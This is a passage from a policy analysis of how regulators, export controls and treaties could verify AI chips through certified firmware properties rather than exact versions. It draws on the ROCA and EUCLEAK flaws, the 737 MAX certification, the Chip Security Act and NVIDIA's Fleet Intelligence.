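Sadeghi and Stüble thought a redesigned security chip could meet both requirements, because everyone already has to trust the chip. But a trustworthy chip guarantees only that the certificate matches the loaded firmware, and the certifier may still have misjudged that firmware.

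The conflict is milder if the certifier publishes which builds it has approved, while the operator keeps secret which machines run them. *A Protocol for Property-Based Attestation* (Chen, Landfermann and colleagues, 2006) describes such a scheme, in which the certificates are published and a zero-knowledge proof shows that the machine holds a suitable one. Anyone with a copy of an approved build can then test the certifier's claim about it. In the example data centre, the regulator would have to test all five certified builds instead of one, which is more work but feasible.

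### How a certificate can be wrong

A certifier can examine a build carefully and still miss a flaw. A certificate can also start out correct and become wrong later, because someone finds a new attack or the certifier extends it to an updated build without examining that build. The certifier may also have an interest in approving the build.

All of these give the regulator a valid certificate on a bad build, but the law may treat them very differently. Chen and colleagues write that, in common practice, certifiers are liable only for intentional misbehaviour and not for weaknesses they failed to detect. To prove intent, a regulator would need the certifier's test records, which are often confidential. In *sec-certs*, Janovsky, Jancar and colleagues (2023) analysed the documents behind more than 5,000 certificates from Common Criteria, an international scheme in which accredited laboratories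 evaluate security products. They found that outsiders usually can't repeat a laboratory's work because its steps, tools and results are secret.

The chipmaker is often the natural certifier because it has the source code and test equipment, and could certify a build on the day of release. But it also has the strongest commercial reason to approve its own work. An independent laboratory reduces this conflict but doesn't remove it, since the vendor usually pays the laboratory.

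Vendors can also influence what a certificate covers. Janovsky and colleagues cite a network camera that was certified on the assumption that no attacker could connect a malicious device to the local network, so the laboratory probably never tested the network interface. A certificate that an AI chip "enforces licences" could similarly depend on the assumption that nobody tampers with the chip's clock.

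### ROCA and Estonia's identity cards

Infineon makes security chips for identity cards, passports and computers. *ROCA* (Nemec, Sys and colleagues, 2017) showed that Infineon's code for generating RSA keys, which people use to sign and encrypt data, chose prime numbers with a recognisable structure. An attacker could therefore work out a private key from the public key alone, at a cost of at most about $80 in computing time for a 1,024-bit key and $40,000 for a 2,048-bit key.

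The flaw had been in certified devices since at least 2012. Nemec and colleagues found it in January 2017 by statistically analysing many keys from smart cards, without disassembling a chip or its code. They told Infineon on 1 February and the public on 16 October. By then they had confirmed about 760,000 vulnerable keys. Hackaday's *Bad RSA Library Leaves Millions of Keys Vulnerable* (2017) put the number of affected Estonian identity cards at 750,000.

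Estonia's government learned of the problem only in early September, shortly before municipal elections in which people could use the cards to vote online. An Austrian health provider had warned all EU members on 20 June, but the warning named two other smart-card products and a company that built on Infineon's chips, not Infineon itself.

Janovsky and colleagues tried to trace the Estonian cards from that warning. The certificates of the two named products led them to the certificates of two Infineon chips, both offered with version 1.02.013 of the RSA library. More than 100 other certificates referred to those chips, but the Estonian card's certificate did not, because the card used a different chip with the same library. They reached it only by starting from every chip with that library version. Estonia could not have made this connection from a certificate that merely promised secure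 key generation.

However, owners could also find out whether a device had the flaw without knowing its firmware version. Nemec and colleagues released tools that recognise a vulnerable public key, and considered testing a freshly generated key the only reliable way to tell. CERT-EU's *Security Advisory 2017-023* (2017) told organisations to use these tools or ask their vendors. Most flaws don't leave such a visible trace. A regulator could let the licence on one chip expire and see whether the chip slows down, but this wouldn't reveal a hidden way around the check.

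### EUCLEAK and some 80 evaluations

On 3 September 2024, *EUCLEAK* (Roche, 2024) described another flaw in Infineon's cryptographic library. When a chip signed data with a widely used method called ECDSA, the duration of one step varied slightly with a secret number, and the chip's electromagnetic emissions revealed the variation. With a few minutes' physical access and about €10,000 of equipment, an attacker could copy the secret key from a YubiKey 5, a small device that people use to log in to websites. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at demanding levels.

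YubiKey owners needed the exact firmware version to know whether they were affected. GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2024-45678* (2024) lists YubiKey 5 devices with firmware before 5.7.0 and Yubico's YubiHSM 2 with firmware before 2.4.0 as affected. Kondziela (2025), in *Adventures in EM Side-channel Attacks*, reproduced the attack and agreed that YubiKeys with firmware 5.7 or later are safe from it.

Owners of other products had less information. Roche suspected that every Infineon security chip with the company's library was vulnerable, but Infineon neither clearly confirmed nor denied this. Roche therefore used public certification documents, which name the library versions, to work out which chip families were probably affected. This would have been much harder if the documents had listed only properties rather than versions.

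An outsider can find a certifier's mistake but may still lack the access needed to do the certifier's job. In July 2024, Infineon offered Roche a chip with a repaired library to test. Roche declined because the repair would be hard to confirm without the source code, and left the check to the evaluation laboratory, which has access to it.

Certification may still be useful despite two famous failures. Janovsky and colleagues found that products evaluated to higher levels tended to have less severe vulnerabilities (rank correlation −0.28), but hardly fewer of them. Of the vulnerabilities they matched to certified products, 59% became public only after certification. Their analysis of timing and severity left out smart cards, whose makers rarely report flaws to the public database it relied on. A regulator should expect some certificates to be wrong even if every certifier is honest and competent.

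### When the patched build has no certificate

When Roche published the attack, the vulnerable versions of Infineon's library had Common Criteria certificates, but as far as Roche knew, the repaired version had not yet passed an evaluation.

The same gap appears under FIPS 140-3, the US government's standard for cryptographic modules, the hardware or software that encrypts and signs data. According to *FIPS Validation and Updates, Patches, and CVEs* (2016, last updated August 2026), from the US standards agency NIST, each certificate names the vendor, the exact version that a laboratory tested and the environment it ran in. If the vendor patches the module, the old version keeps its validation, but the patched version has none until a laboratory has tested it.

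NIST nevertheless strongly recommends patching. It advises agencies to deal with known risks quickly and vendors to follow up with the faster revalidation it offers for security fixes. It leaves the final decision to each organisation because the validation programme has neither the information nor the authority to make it.

This advice is easier to follow when the regulator can see versions. Suppose a chipmaker repairs a flaw in build C by releasing build F on 1 March, and the certifier needs 45 days to examine it. An operator that moves its 1,450 chips to build F at once will see them all fail until mid-April, while a slower operator's chips on build C keep passing. A regulator that sees only "pass" or "fail" would penalise the more careful operator. It also couldn't distinguish the patched chips from chips with altered firmware.

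A third result, "pending", would solve most of this. The chipmaker would send the certifier the measurement of build F on the day of release, and chips running that build would report "pending" for up to 60 days. NIST's *Caveats* includes a similar warning, which marks some validations as interim, but a module gets that warning after a laboratory has fully tested the module. A status that begins before testing is riskier, because a chipmaker could release one "security fix" after another and never have a build examined. The regulator could refuse to allow a second pending build for a chip model until the certifier had finished with the first.

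### Boeing employees as certifiers

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) delegates some of its certification work to manufacturers. For the Boeing 737 MAX, Boeing's own employees did this delegated work, and investigators for the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) reported inherent conflicts of interest among them.

The FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing 346 people in all. Flight-control software called MCAS contributed to both accidents. The committee's Democratic staff wrote its final report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which blamed Boeing's faulty assumptions and lack of transparency, and "grossly insufficient oversight" by the FAA, which it considered too close to Boeing. Boeing and the FAA suggested that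 the certification had complied with the rules, and the committee took this as evidence that the rules didn't work.

The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established process. But according to *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes*, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. World of Aviation reported that the FAA office that oversaw Boeing had just 47 employees.

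The FAA knew which aircraft model it was certifying and had the authority to ask about its software, so secrecy about versions was not the problem here. Having every exact firmware measurement would let a regulator check a certificate, but the regulator could still fail in the same way if it had too few engineers to question the certifier.

The aircraft also differed from what the FAA had approved. A warning that tells pilots when two sensors disagree didn't work on more than 80% of 737 MAX aircraft. Representatives DeFazio and Larsen, who led the House investigation, wrote that Boeing kept building aircraft with the fault and concealed it from the FAA for more than a year. An exact firmware measurement would reveal such a difference, unless the approved copy already had the fault.

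A panel of outside experts that reviewed the FAA's process defended delegation, concluding that it was effective and had helped make American aviation the safest in the world, according to FreightWaves' *Experts' review defends FAA certification process that approved 737 MAX*. The panel wanted changes but opposed dismantling the system. Manufacturers usually know their own products better than an agency can, and this is at least as true of AI chips as of aircraft. But aviation has independent crash investigations, which eventually expose bad approvals. An AI chip that fails to enforce its licence causes no crash to prompt an investigation, so a regulator that lets chipmakers certify their own firmware has to actively look for mistakes.

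### A second certifier

A second certifier is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose each certifier approves one bad build in ten. If their mistakes are independent, one bad build in 100 gets past both. If the second certifier uses similar tests and misses 80% of the bad builds that the first one missed, eight in 100 get past both.

EUCLEAK suggests that certifiers' mistakes can be very similar. If each of the 80 evaluations had had an independent 1% chance of finding the flaw, there would have been a 55% chance that at least one found it. Many of these evaluations covered successive versions of the same chips, and Janovsky and colleagues note that the same laboratory usually re-evaluates a product. Roche succeeded partly by taking a different approach, which was to buy a cheap smart card with a similar chip to practise on and then spend two years, on and off,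 on one library.

A chipmaker that chose both certifiers could pick two lenient ones, so the regulator should choose the second and pay it from a levy on chipmakers. Cost is the main drawback. A Common Criteria evaluation can take months or years and cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Checking one firmware property should be cheaper, but chipmakers release new builds far more often than most vendors seek new certificates.

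### Random audits in a secure room

Audits of randomly chosen certificates cost less than examining every build twice. They can also protect a chipmaker's secrets if they take place in a secure room:

1. The regulator picks a certificate at random from a complete register, so that the certifier can't steer it towards easy cases.
2. The chipmaker brings the source code and the tools that turn it into firmware.
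3. The auditor compiles the code and checks that the measurement of the result matches the one in the certificate. Otherwise the chipmaker could present a cleaner build than the one it shipped.
4. The auditor repeats the certifier's tests and adds some of its own, since the same tests would probably miss the same flaws.
5. The auditor leaves with a verdict on the certificate, but without the code, the version or the measurement.

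If a fraction f of certificates is wrong and the auditor examines k of them, the probability of finding at least one wrong certificate is

1 − (1 − f)^k.

If 5% of certificates are wrong, auditing 20 of them has a 64% chance of finding at least one wrong certificate, and auditing 59 has a 95% chance. The 5% is only an illustration, because nobody knows the true share for firmware. Janovsky and colleagues matched 88 of 1,631 active Common Criteria certificates, also about 5%, to a published vulnerability, but a product can have a vulnerability without its certificate being false.

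The formula assumes that an audit always recognises a faulty build. If it does so only with probability d, f has to be replaced by f × d:

| Chance that an audit recognises a faulty build | Chance that 20 audits find at least one | Audits needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 64% | 59 |
| 50% | 40% | 119 |
| 10% | 10% | 598 |

For a flaw as subtle as EUCLEAK, even 10% may be too high. Audits are better at catching a certifier that skipped its tests or ignored their results. Fifty-nine clean audits would be good evidence against widespread carelessness, but weak evidence that no build has a subtle flaw.

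The formula also assumes a large number of certificates. If there are only 40 and two are wrong, auditing 20 different certificates has a 76% chance of finding at least one of the wrong ones. The example data centre has only five builds, so a regulator could audit all of them. A regulator that audits a sample should draw it from the list of builds rather than the list of chips, because a random chip runs build A 60% of the time and build E almost never.

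Random audits are weak against a single corrupt decision. If a certifier knowingly approves one bad build among 100, auditing 20 at random has only a 20% chance of finding it. The penalty would have to be more than five times the certifier's gain to make cheating unprofitable on average. The regulator should therefore reserve some audits for suspicious cases, such as a build that runs on only a few chips according to the build tags. If one company designs the chip, runs the data centre and certifies the firmware, a property certificate is little more than the company's own word, and the regulator should audit every build.

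### A public log and the power to revoke

A public log of certified builds would let outsiders help check the certifier's judgement. Each entry would contain a build's measurement, the property certified, the date and the certifier's signature. Verifiers would reject any certificate that wasn't in the log, so the certifier couldn't issue a secret certificate to a favoured operator. Researchers like Roche could look up which builds had been approved and test the ones they could obtain.

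Such a log would reveal almost nothing new about firmware builds already in NVIDIA's public catalogue, and it wouldn't show which machines run them. For an unannounced build, the certifier could log a sealed entry, made by hashing the measurement together with a random number, and open it after the product launches. Until then, only the auditors in the secure room could check the build's certificate. Competitors could still count the sealed entries and guess how often the company revises its firmware.

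When an audit or an outsider finds a bad build, the certifier may be slow to revoke its certificate, because doing so would mean admitting its own mistake. In the 2006 design by Chen and colleagues, the regulator and the operator can agree on a list of revoked builds without involving the certifier. Each machine then proves that its build is not on the list, without revealing which build it runs. If the regulator listed build C, the 1,450 chips running it could not produce the proof, and the regulator would learn only that the other 8,550 run something else.

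Combined with a public log, this nearly satisfies both of Sadeghi and Stüble's requirements. The regulator learns which chips run a build only when it has a reason to reject that build. But it could learn every chip's version by adding each build in turn to the list of rejected builds, so it should have to publish a reason for each addition.

Publishing the reason for a revocation would also help everyone else interpret it. Janovsky and colleagues found 43 Common Criteria certificates that were valid for less than a year, and couldn't tell whether anyone had withdrawn them early. Only two of the 43 products had a known vulnerability. Certificates can also lapse for administrative reasons. NIST scheduled all certificates under the older FIPS 140-2 standard to move to a historical list after 21 September 2026, whether or not the products had flaws. An operator who knows only that a certificate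 is no longer valid can't tell whether to replace its firmware immediately or at the next scheduled maintenance.

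## When export control and domestic licensing can accept properties alone

The cases so far suggest that a regulator can do without routine access to exact firmware versions if five conditions hold. These conditions come from the preceding arguments, not from any law or standard.

1. The property answers the regulator's actual question. Proof that firmware is genuine, for example, doesn't show that it enforces a licence.
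2. The certifier is independent of the companies whose chips it certifies, or is at least accountable for a wrong certificate.
3. The regulator has some other evidence that doesn't depend on the firmware or the certifier, such as an inspection or an electricity meter.
4. The regulator can still put things right if it learns of a failure months late.
5. The regulator can obtain the exact version when it has cause, from someone it has power over and soon enough to act on it.

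A regulator always needs the right property and a way to get the exact firmware version. It can be more flexible about who certifies the property, because a chipmaker could certify its own chips if inspectors often checked the results. How much checking is needed depends mostly on how bad it would be to discover a problem late.

Operators would be safer from theft even if the regulator could demand a version whenever it had cause, because the regulator would hold only a few versions from past investigations. But without firmware records, the regulator may never have cause to ask, so its other evidence has to be good enough to raise suspicion on its own.

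### What the Chip Security Act would require

Export control is mostly about where a chip is and who controls it. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, but smugglers get around the restrictions. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, calls it indisputable that chips are reaching China and other unauthorised countries, though nobody knows how many.

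The Chip Security Act is meant to help the US government find out where exported chips have gone. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), the committee approved the bill on 26 March. In June, a Michigan congressman filed a version of it as an amendment to the annual defence bill. That text, Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for AI data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism has to allow reliable verification of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip to a "destination of concern", which means a country under a US arms embargo or any other that Commerce names. It can take several forms:

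| Mechanism | Who or what supplies the evidence | Role of the chip's firmware |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic on-site audits or inventories | an inspector who sees the chips | none |
| Periodic attestations that all chips are accounted for | a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary, or another entity that Commerce considers reliable | none |
| Ping-based location verification | a trusted "landmark" server that exchanges messages with the chip | may answer the message |
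| Other mechanisms that Commerce finds convincing | depends on the mechanism | depends on the mechanism |

In the bill, "attestation" means a company's statement about its chips, not a report signed by the chip. An exporter could satisfy the first two options without any evidence from firmware.

Huizenga's text does not require anyone to disclose a firmware version. It also states that it does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch or other mechanism that may hinder a chip's functions, or a location check that needs physical changes to the hardware. When Commerce later considers stricter mechanisms, it must prioritize reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity.

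The text does let Commerce use its final rule to require companies to tell BIS, the department's export-control agency, when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be. Companies would first get a reasonable time to check or repair the mechanism. This comes close to reporting a property, because BIS would learn of failures and signs of tampering but not of firmware builds. The committee's March version required such a rule, according to passages quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026).

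The bill is now close to passing. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) cites a Politico report that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures on 3 December. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that he was the last lawmaker whose approval the plan needed. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other export-control bills to the defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. As of 4 December they had not released the final text, so it may differ from Huizenga's version.

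### Can anyone verify where a chip is?

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises an interview that Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, gave to MIT Technology Review on 12 November. Foster said that NVIDIA's representatives had answered technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this", although they never put it in writing. NVIDIA did not respond to the magazine's requests for comment.

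Foster has an interest in the bill's success, and the association represents other chipmakers who may find tracking harder than NVIDIA does. CSET's assessment is more useful because it compares the methods. CSET concludes that location verification is feasible at a "non-trivial" cost and would give investigators leads, but that its shortcomings have received too little attention. It recommends a central ping-based system, with physical inspections to follow up on suspicious results.

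A ping check measures how long a chip takes to answer a server at a known location. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 km in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 300 km away. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a reply from there would take at least 17 milliseconds. An operator can delay a reply to make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not closer.

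The firmware doesn't have to report the chip's location truthfully, because the server works that out from the delay, but it does have to keep the chip's signing key secret. If a smuggler could copy the key, a computer in Singapore could answer for a chip in Shenzhen. A regulator can therefore tell which country the chip is in from the timing and a certificate that the signing key can't leave the chip.

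Location checks are less useful if an export licence names a particular building. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites CSET's estimate that ping checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, so they can't reliably distinguish neighbouring data centres. Knowing the firmware version wouldn't make them more accurate.

Certifiers can also be wrong about whether a chip protects its key, as they were for 14 years with Infineon's security chips. Suppose the example data centre is in Malaysia and someone publishes a way to extract the key from chips on build C. BIS could no longer trust the location reports of 1,450 chips and would want to know which ones they were. If BIS could get the list from the operator or the chipmaker within a day, it would lose little by not already having it, because sending inspectors would probably take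 longer.

Inspectors also provide evidence that doesn't depend on any key. If 50 of the 10,000 chips were missing, an inspector who asked to see 200 chips chosen at random by serial number would have a 64% chance of finding at least one missing. Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that the bill calls for "periodic" rather than random inspections, which gives operators time to prepare. Advance notice matters somewhat less for missing chips than for hidden ones, since the operator would have to bring the missing chips back. But an operator with weeks of notice might manage that, so Commerce should make at least some inspections unannounced.

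The hardest condition for export control to meet is correcting the harm afterwards, because the US government is unlikely to recover a chip that has reached China. But the damage builds up gradually. Five missing chips provide five chip-years of computing in a year, while 1,450 missing chips provide about 121 chip-years in a month. BIS can tolerate a slow check that misses a handful of chips, but it needs a fast one for large losses, which pings and inspections are also most likely to reveal. Knowing exact firmware versions would not enable BIS to recover the chips in either case.

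### Who is using the chip

A customer in China can rent a chip that stays in Malaysia and train a model on it over the internet. In November 2026 BIS issued rules meant to stop companies from avoiding export restrictions this way. The rules require a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*).

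Neither location checks nor property certificates can show who is renting a chip. The same firmware runs whether the customer is in Kuala Lumpur or Beijing, so knowing the exact version wouldn't identify the customer either, and this gap is no reason to require exact versions instead of properties. BIS has to learn who the customer is from contracts, payments and the operator's own background checks, and should spend its effort on getting those records rather than lists of firmware builds.

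Firmware versions might occasionally help BIS. If a customer insisted on an unusual build, and chips at several data centres moved to it in the same week, BIS might suspect that one company was renting all of them. That would be a weak reason to collect every operator's versions, particularly since a customer with something to hide could use build A.

### What NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence reports

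On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that mainly rent out GPUs) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Bloomberg reported that NVIDIA had previously opposed tighter controls, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*.

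Fleet Intelligence uses an agent, a program that the operator installs on the computer hosting the GPUs. According to NVIDIA's public description (2026), the agent monitors power, temperature, utilisation, memory and the NVIDIA drivers. NVIDIA explains on its developer site that the agent also sends the GPU's signed measurements to the company's attestation service, which returns a pass or a fail. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the system estimates location from the server's telemetry and communication delays.

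The software also records versions. According to NVIDIA's user documentation, an operator who clicks on a machine sees its GPU driver version and other version details. Release 1.6 added firmware, driver, kernel and agent versions to the main inventory, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*. Martin describes the software as a managed service, so NVIDIA presumably holds this inventory too.

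BIS's access is less clear. When discussing audits, NVIDIA mentions identity and location but not versions. Voltgrid News notes that the company hasn't said whether it will share data with BIS outside audits, when the requirement starts, which GPU models it covers or what happens to an operator that refuses. If auditors see only identity and location, the arrangement will resemble property reporting, with the exact versions held back in case they're needed.

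It has two technical weaknesses. First, the agent runs on the operator's computer and NVIDIA publishes the agent's source code, so an operator could alter any data that the chip doesn't sign. The attestation service would not detect this, because it checks the GPU's firmware and not the location the host reports. Second, according to a Tech Times report cited by Voltgrid News, NVIDIA supports the attestation used by Fleet Intelligence only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. A neocloud with 10,000 H100s would have to rely on the unsigned data, even though the H100 can produce signed reports.

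A smuggler could also switch the agent off. BIS would then receive neither the chip's firmware version nor its properties, but the missing reports would still be informative if someone had a list of the chips that should be reporting. CSET therefore wants a single entity to know where each chip is supposed to be, even after it changes hands several times.

### The chipmaker as certifier

NVIDIA makes the chips, verifies their firmware and, with Fleet Intelligence, supplies the software that locates them. It also earns money from the customers it would be reporting. If a neocloud with 10,000 GPUs and another 20,000 on order began to fail its location checks, NVIDIA would have a commercial reason to accept an innocent explanation.

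NVIDIA also has reasons to be strict. Under Huizenga's text, breaking the new rules would violate export law and carry its existing penalties. Congress is already investigating how NVIDIA's chips reached China, and the company is creating the post of chief compliance officer, who will report to both the board and the chief executive. This makes NVIDIA more accountable than a certifier that faces no penalty. But public attention may fade, and the penalties may not apply to a certifier that merely gives customers the benefit of the doubt.

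Another difficulty is that a regulator that depends on a chipmaker to say what its chips can do may get an answer influenced by the rules the chipmaker wants. In the dispute over feasibility, if Foster's account is accurate, a group that speaks for NVIDIA publicly told the government that tracking might be infeasible, while NVIDIA's own engineers or lobbyists considered it straightforward.

CSET recommends that a third party certified by BIS run the landmark and reporting servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. The third party would measure the replies and decide which chips to report. NVIDIA could certify that its firmware protects the signing key, which it is best placed to do because it has the source code. A neocloud could then cheat only if the key leaked or the third party cooperated.

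Giving BIS the exact versions would do less to remove the conflict. BIS could check that a chip runs the build NVIDIA certified, but it would still be relying on NVIDIA's reference values and would not learn whether NVIDIA had overlooked a suspicious location.

### The power to demand records

Export law already lets the Commerce Department demand records, and Huizenga's text would leave that power intact. The text would also let Commerce keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. Commerce could require anyone involved in designing, making, selling, guarding or exporting the chip to supply the information needed for that record, such as "essential information relating to the chip security mechanisms."

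Commerce could plausibly use this clause to ask how a chip answers a ping and which firmware releases protect the key. A standing order to file every chip's firmware version would be harder to justify, because the record consists of locations and users. But if a location check failed, or someone found a flaw in build C, the version would clearly be relevant, and Commerce could probably get it under the older power even if a court read the new clause narrowly.

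NVIDIA's inventory makes this power much more useful. A Malaysian neocloud might ignore a demand from Washington, or its government might tell it to, but NVIDIA can't easily ignore one because it is an American company. For chips covered by Fleet Intelligence, Commerce could therefore ask NVIDIA, rather than the operator, for the firmware versions. But foreign operators have a reason to distrust the software, since a company subject to American orders would hold their versions.

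Confidentiality is reasonably well protected within the United States, because Huizenga's text extends the secrecy rules of export law to the new information. The larger gap is that the text doesn't require companies to keep a history of firmware versions, so a demand in September may produce only the versions current that day. Commerce should require such a history in its rule or in individual licences, as the UN does for vehicle software.

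The text allows mechanisms that vary by region and by party, so Commerce could also set different reporting requirements for different operators. A neocloud with a good record could report only location and a pass result, while one that had lost chips before might have to file exact versions every month. This would give operators a reason to behave well, and Commerce could watch the few it worries about without collecting everyone's versions.

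On balance, BIS can accept properties alone for routine location checks if someone other than the chipmaker runs the servers, inspectors make some unannounced visits, and a company within reach of US law keeps the version history. BIS should not treat a pass from the chipmaker's own service as proof of a chip's location without other evidence, even if the pass includes the exact firmware version.

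### Licensing large training runs at home

A domestic regulator usually knows where the data centre is and who owns it, and can send inspectors or impose a fine, but it needs to find out what the chips are doing. Huizenga's text doesn't direct Commerce to apply the new requirements to chips inside the United States, so a licensing system would need a separate law. Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced GPUs and a licence check before a chip could connect. Such a system would depend on firmware far more than a location check does, because the firmware would have to stop unlicensed chips from working.

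The difficulty of certifying a property varies a great deal between possible rules:

| Property | How a laboratory could test it | Other evidence | Does the regulator need the exact version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debug access is off | try to open a debug connection | very little | only after an incident |
| The chip slows down without a licence | let a licence expire | the chip uses less power | only after an incident |
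| The chip counts every operation | run calculations of known size | an electricity meter, within a wide margin | a history of builds for the whole counting period |
| The operations belong to one training run | firmware probably can't tell | training logs, staff interviews | it wouldn't help |

Suppose a law requires a licence for any training run above 10²⁵ operations. If each chip in the example data centre averages 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, roughly what an H100 achieves in a large training run, the 10,000 chips perform about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day and reach the threshold after 29 days.

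A laboratory can test whether a chip counts operations correctly by running a workload of known size. Multiplying two n × n matrices takes about 2n³ operations, so with n = 8,192 the count should rise by 1.1 × 10¹². The laboratory would have to repeat the test for each number format the chip supports, because firmware might count 16-bit operations correctly but miss 8-bit ones. It would also have to vary the matrices, because firmware designed to cheat could detect a standard test matrix, as Volkswagen's software detected the speed profile of the official emissions test.

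A count also has to be right all the time, because a chip that fails to count for two weeks in June will report too low a total from then on. Resetting the counter during a firmware update would have the same effect, so the certifier has to test the update from each build to the next as well as the builds themselves. Debug access is easier to check, since a regulator who found it off in June can check it again in July without knowing what happened in between.

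### Correcting a wrong count

Suppose the operator trains a model for 30 days, and the regulator later learns that build C counts only half the operations. The chips performed 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, just above the threshold, but reported 9.6 × 10²⁴, just below it.

A regulator that knows which chips ran build C can double their counts and get the right total. With only property certificates, it can't tell how many of the 10,000 chips, if any, the flaw affected. The true total could be anywhere from 9.6 × 10²⁴ to 1.9 × 10²⁵, so the regulator couldn't determine whether the operator had broken the law. To correct the total, it would need to know which version each chip ran throughout the month, not just on the day of the investigation.

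Rare builds matter much less here than for other rules. Even if the five chips on build E recorded no operations, the total would be only 0.05% too low, and those chips alone would need about 160 years to reach the threshold. An operator that wanted to hide a large training run would need a flaw in a common build, and counting builds helps the regulator least in that case. If the chips on build A failed to count half of their operations, the reported total would be 30% too low.

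The power company's meter provides some independent evidence. At about 700 watts each, the 10,000 chips draw 7 megawatts at full load, not including cooling. If the reported count implies that the chips were idle half the time but the meter showed a steady 7 megawatts, the regulator has good reason to investigate. But the energy used per operation varies with the type of work, so the meter probably wouldn't reveal a 7% undercount like build C's. The agent in Fleet Intelligence also reports power, but its readings depend on the operator's machines.

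Even a perfect count of operations leaves the regulator unsure whether they belonged to one run. An operator might have trained a single model with 10²⁵ operations, trained ten smaller models, or spent most of the month answering customers' questions. It could also split one large run between two data centres, with 6 × 10²⁴ operations in each. To distinguish these cases, the regulator needs the training logs and people who can explain them. Knowing the firmware version doesn't resolve the question, as with remote customers in export control.

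### Putting things right after an unlicensed run

If the regulator finds out about a training run in time, it can order the operator to stop, or to keep a finished model offline until it has a licence. Once the operator has published the model, the regulator can't recall the copies. A regulator that reads the counts every three months might learn of a 29-day run two months after it ended. With weekly readings, it would see the run when it was about a quarter of the way to the threshold. Frequent readings of an accurate count would do more to prevent permanent damage than learning the exact firmware version every three months.

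A regulator that accepts properties alone must still be able to get the exact version when it has cause. This is easier for a domestic regulator than for export control abroad, because a domestic regulator can send someone to the data centre the same day. Disclosure also puts a domestic operator's secrets at less risk, because US law protects them better at home.

For simple properties such as "debug access is off", a domestic regulator can accept certificates from an independent laboratory and leave the versions with the operator. For a count of operations, someone other than the operator should hold a complete history of the builds. An independent certifier could keep this history, recalculate the total whenever it found a flaw, and give the regulator the corrected count without the versions. If a company trains models on chips it designed and also certifies their firmware, it has no independent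 certifier, and the regulator should collect the exact versions itself.

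## When treaties between rival states can accept properties alone

Unlike a domestic regulator, a government checking a rival's compliance with a treaty can't replace a certifier, fine an operator or send inspectors on its own authority. Suppose the United States and China agreed to limit the computing power either may use to train an AI model. Neither would accept a certifier chosen by the other, and neither could compel the other's data centres to hand over firmware records. Most of the five conditions for relying on properties would therefore be unmet from the start.

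A neutral inspector who reported only whether each side complied would solve much of this, but Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, think it would be extremely difficult to find one that all major powers trust. Each side also fears inspections because a rival's intelligence service could use a list of firmware versions to find unpatched chips. Property certificates reveal less, but a state has little reason to believe a certificate its rival issued.

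### Checking a warhead without seeing its design

Nuclear arms control has a similar conflict. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia limited warheads on deployed missiles and bombers, and inspectors used radiation detectors only to confirm that objects declared non-nuclear were non-nuclear. A later treaty might also limit warheads in storage. Inspectors would then have to confirm that a closed container holds a real warhead without learning the warhead's design.

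Rival states could verify a nuclear warhead with an attribute check or a template check. An attribute check tests whether the object has characteristics both sides agreed on, such as containing more than 2 kg of plutonium. A template check compares the object's radiation with that of a reference warhead. In both cases, the secret measurements stay behind an information barrier, a set of hardware, software and procedures that shows the inspector only the result, usually as a green or red light.

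Kane, Lemley and colleagues explain in *On Attributes and Templates for Identification of Nuclear Weapons in Arms Control* why templates can be stricter. Warhead designs vary so much that an agreed range wide enough for all of them may also admit objects that aren't weapons, while a narrow range could reveal design secrets. With a template, the two sides needn't agree on any values, because the exact numbers stay behind the barrier.

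A template is useless if the reference warhead is a fake. Kane and colleagues suggest measuring weapons at a deployment site, where at least some presumably work, or many weapons of the same declared type at a depot.

### What the laboratories built

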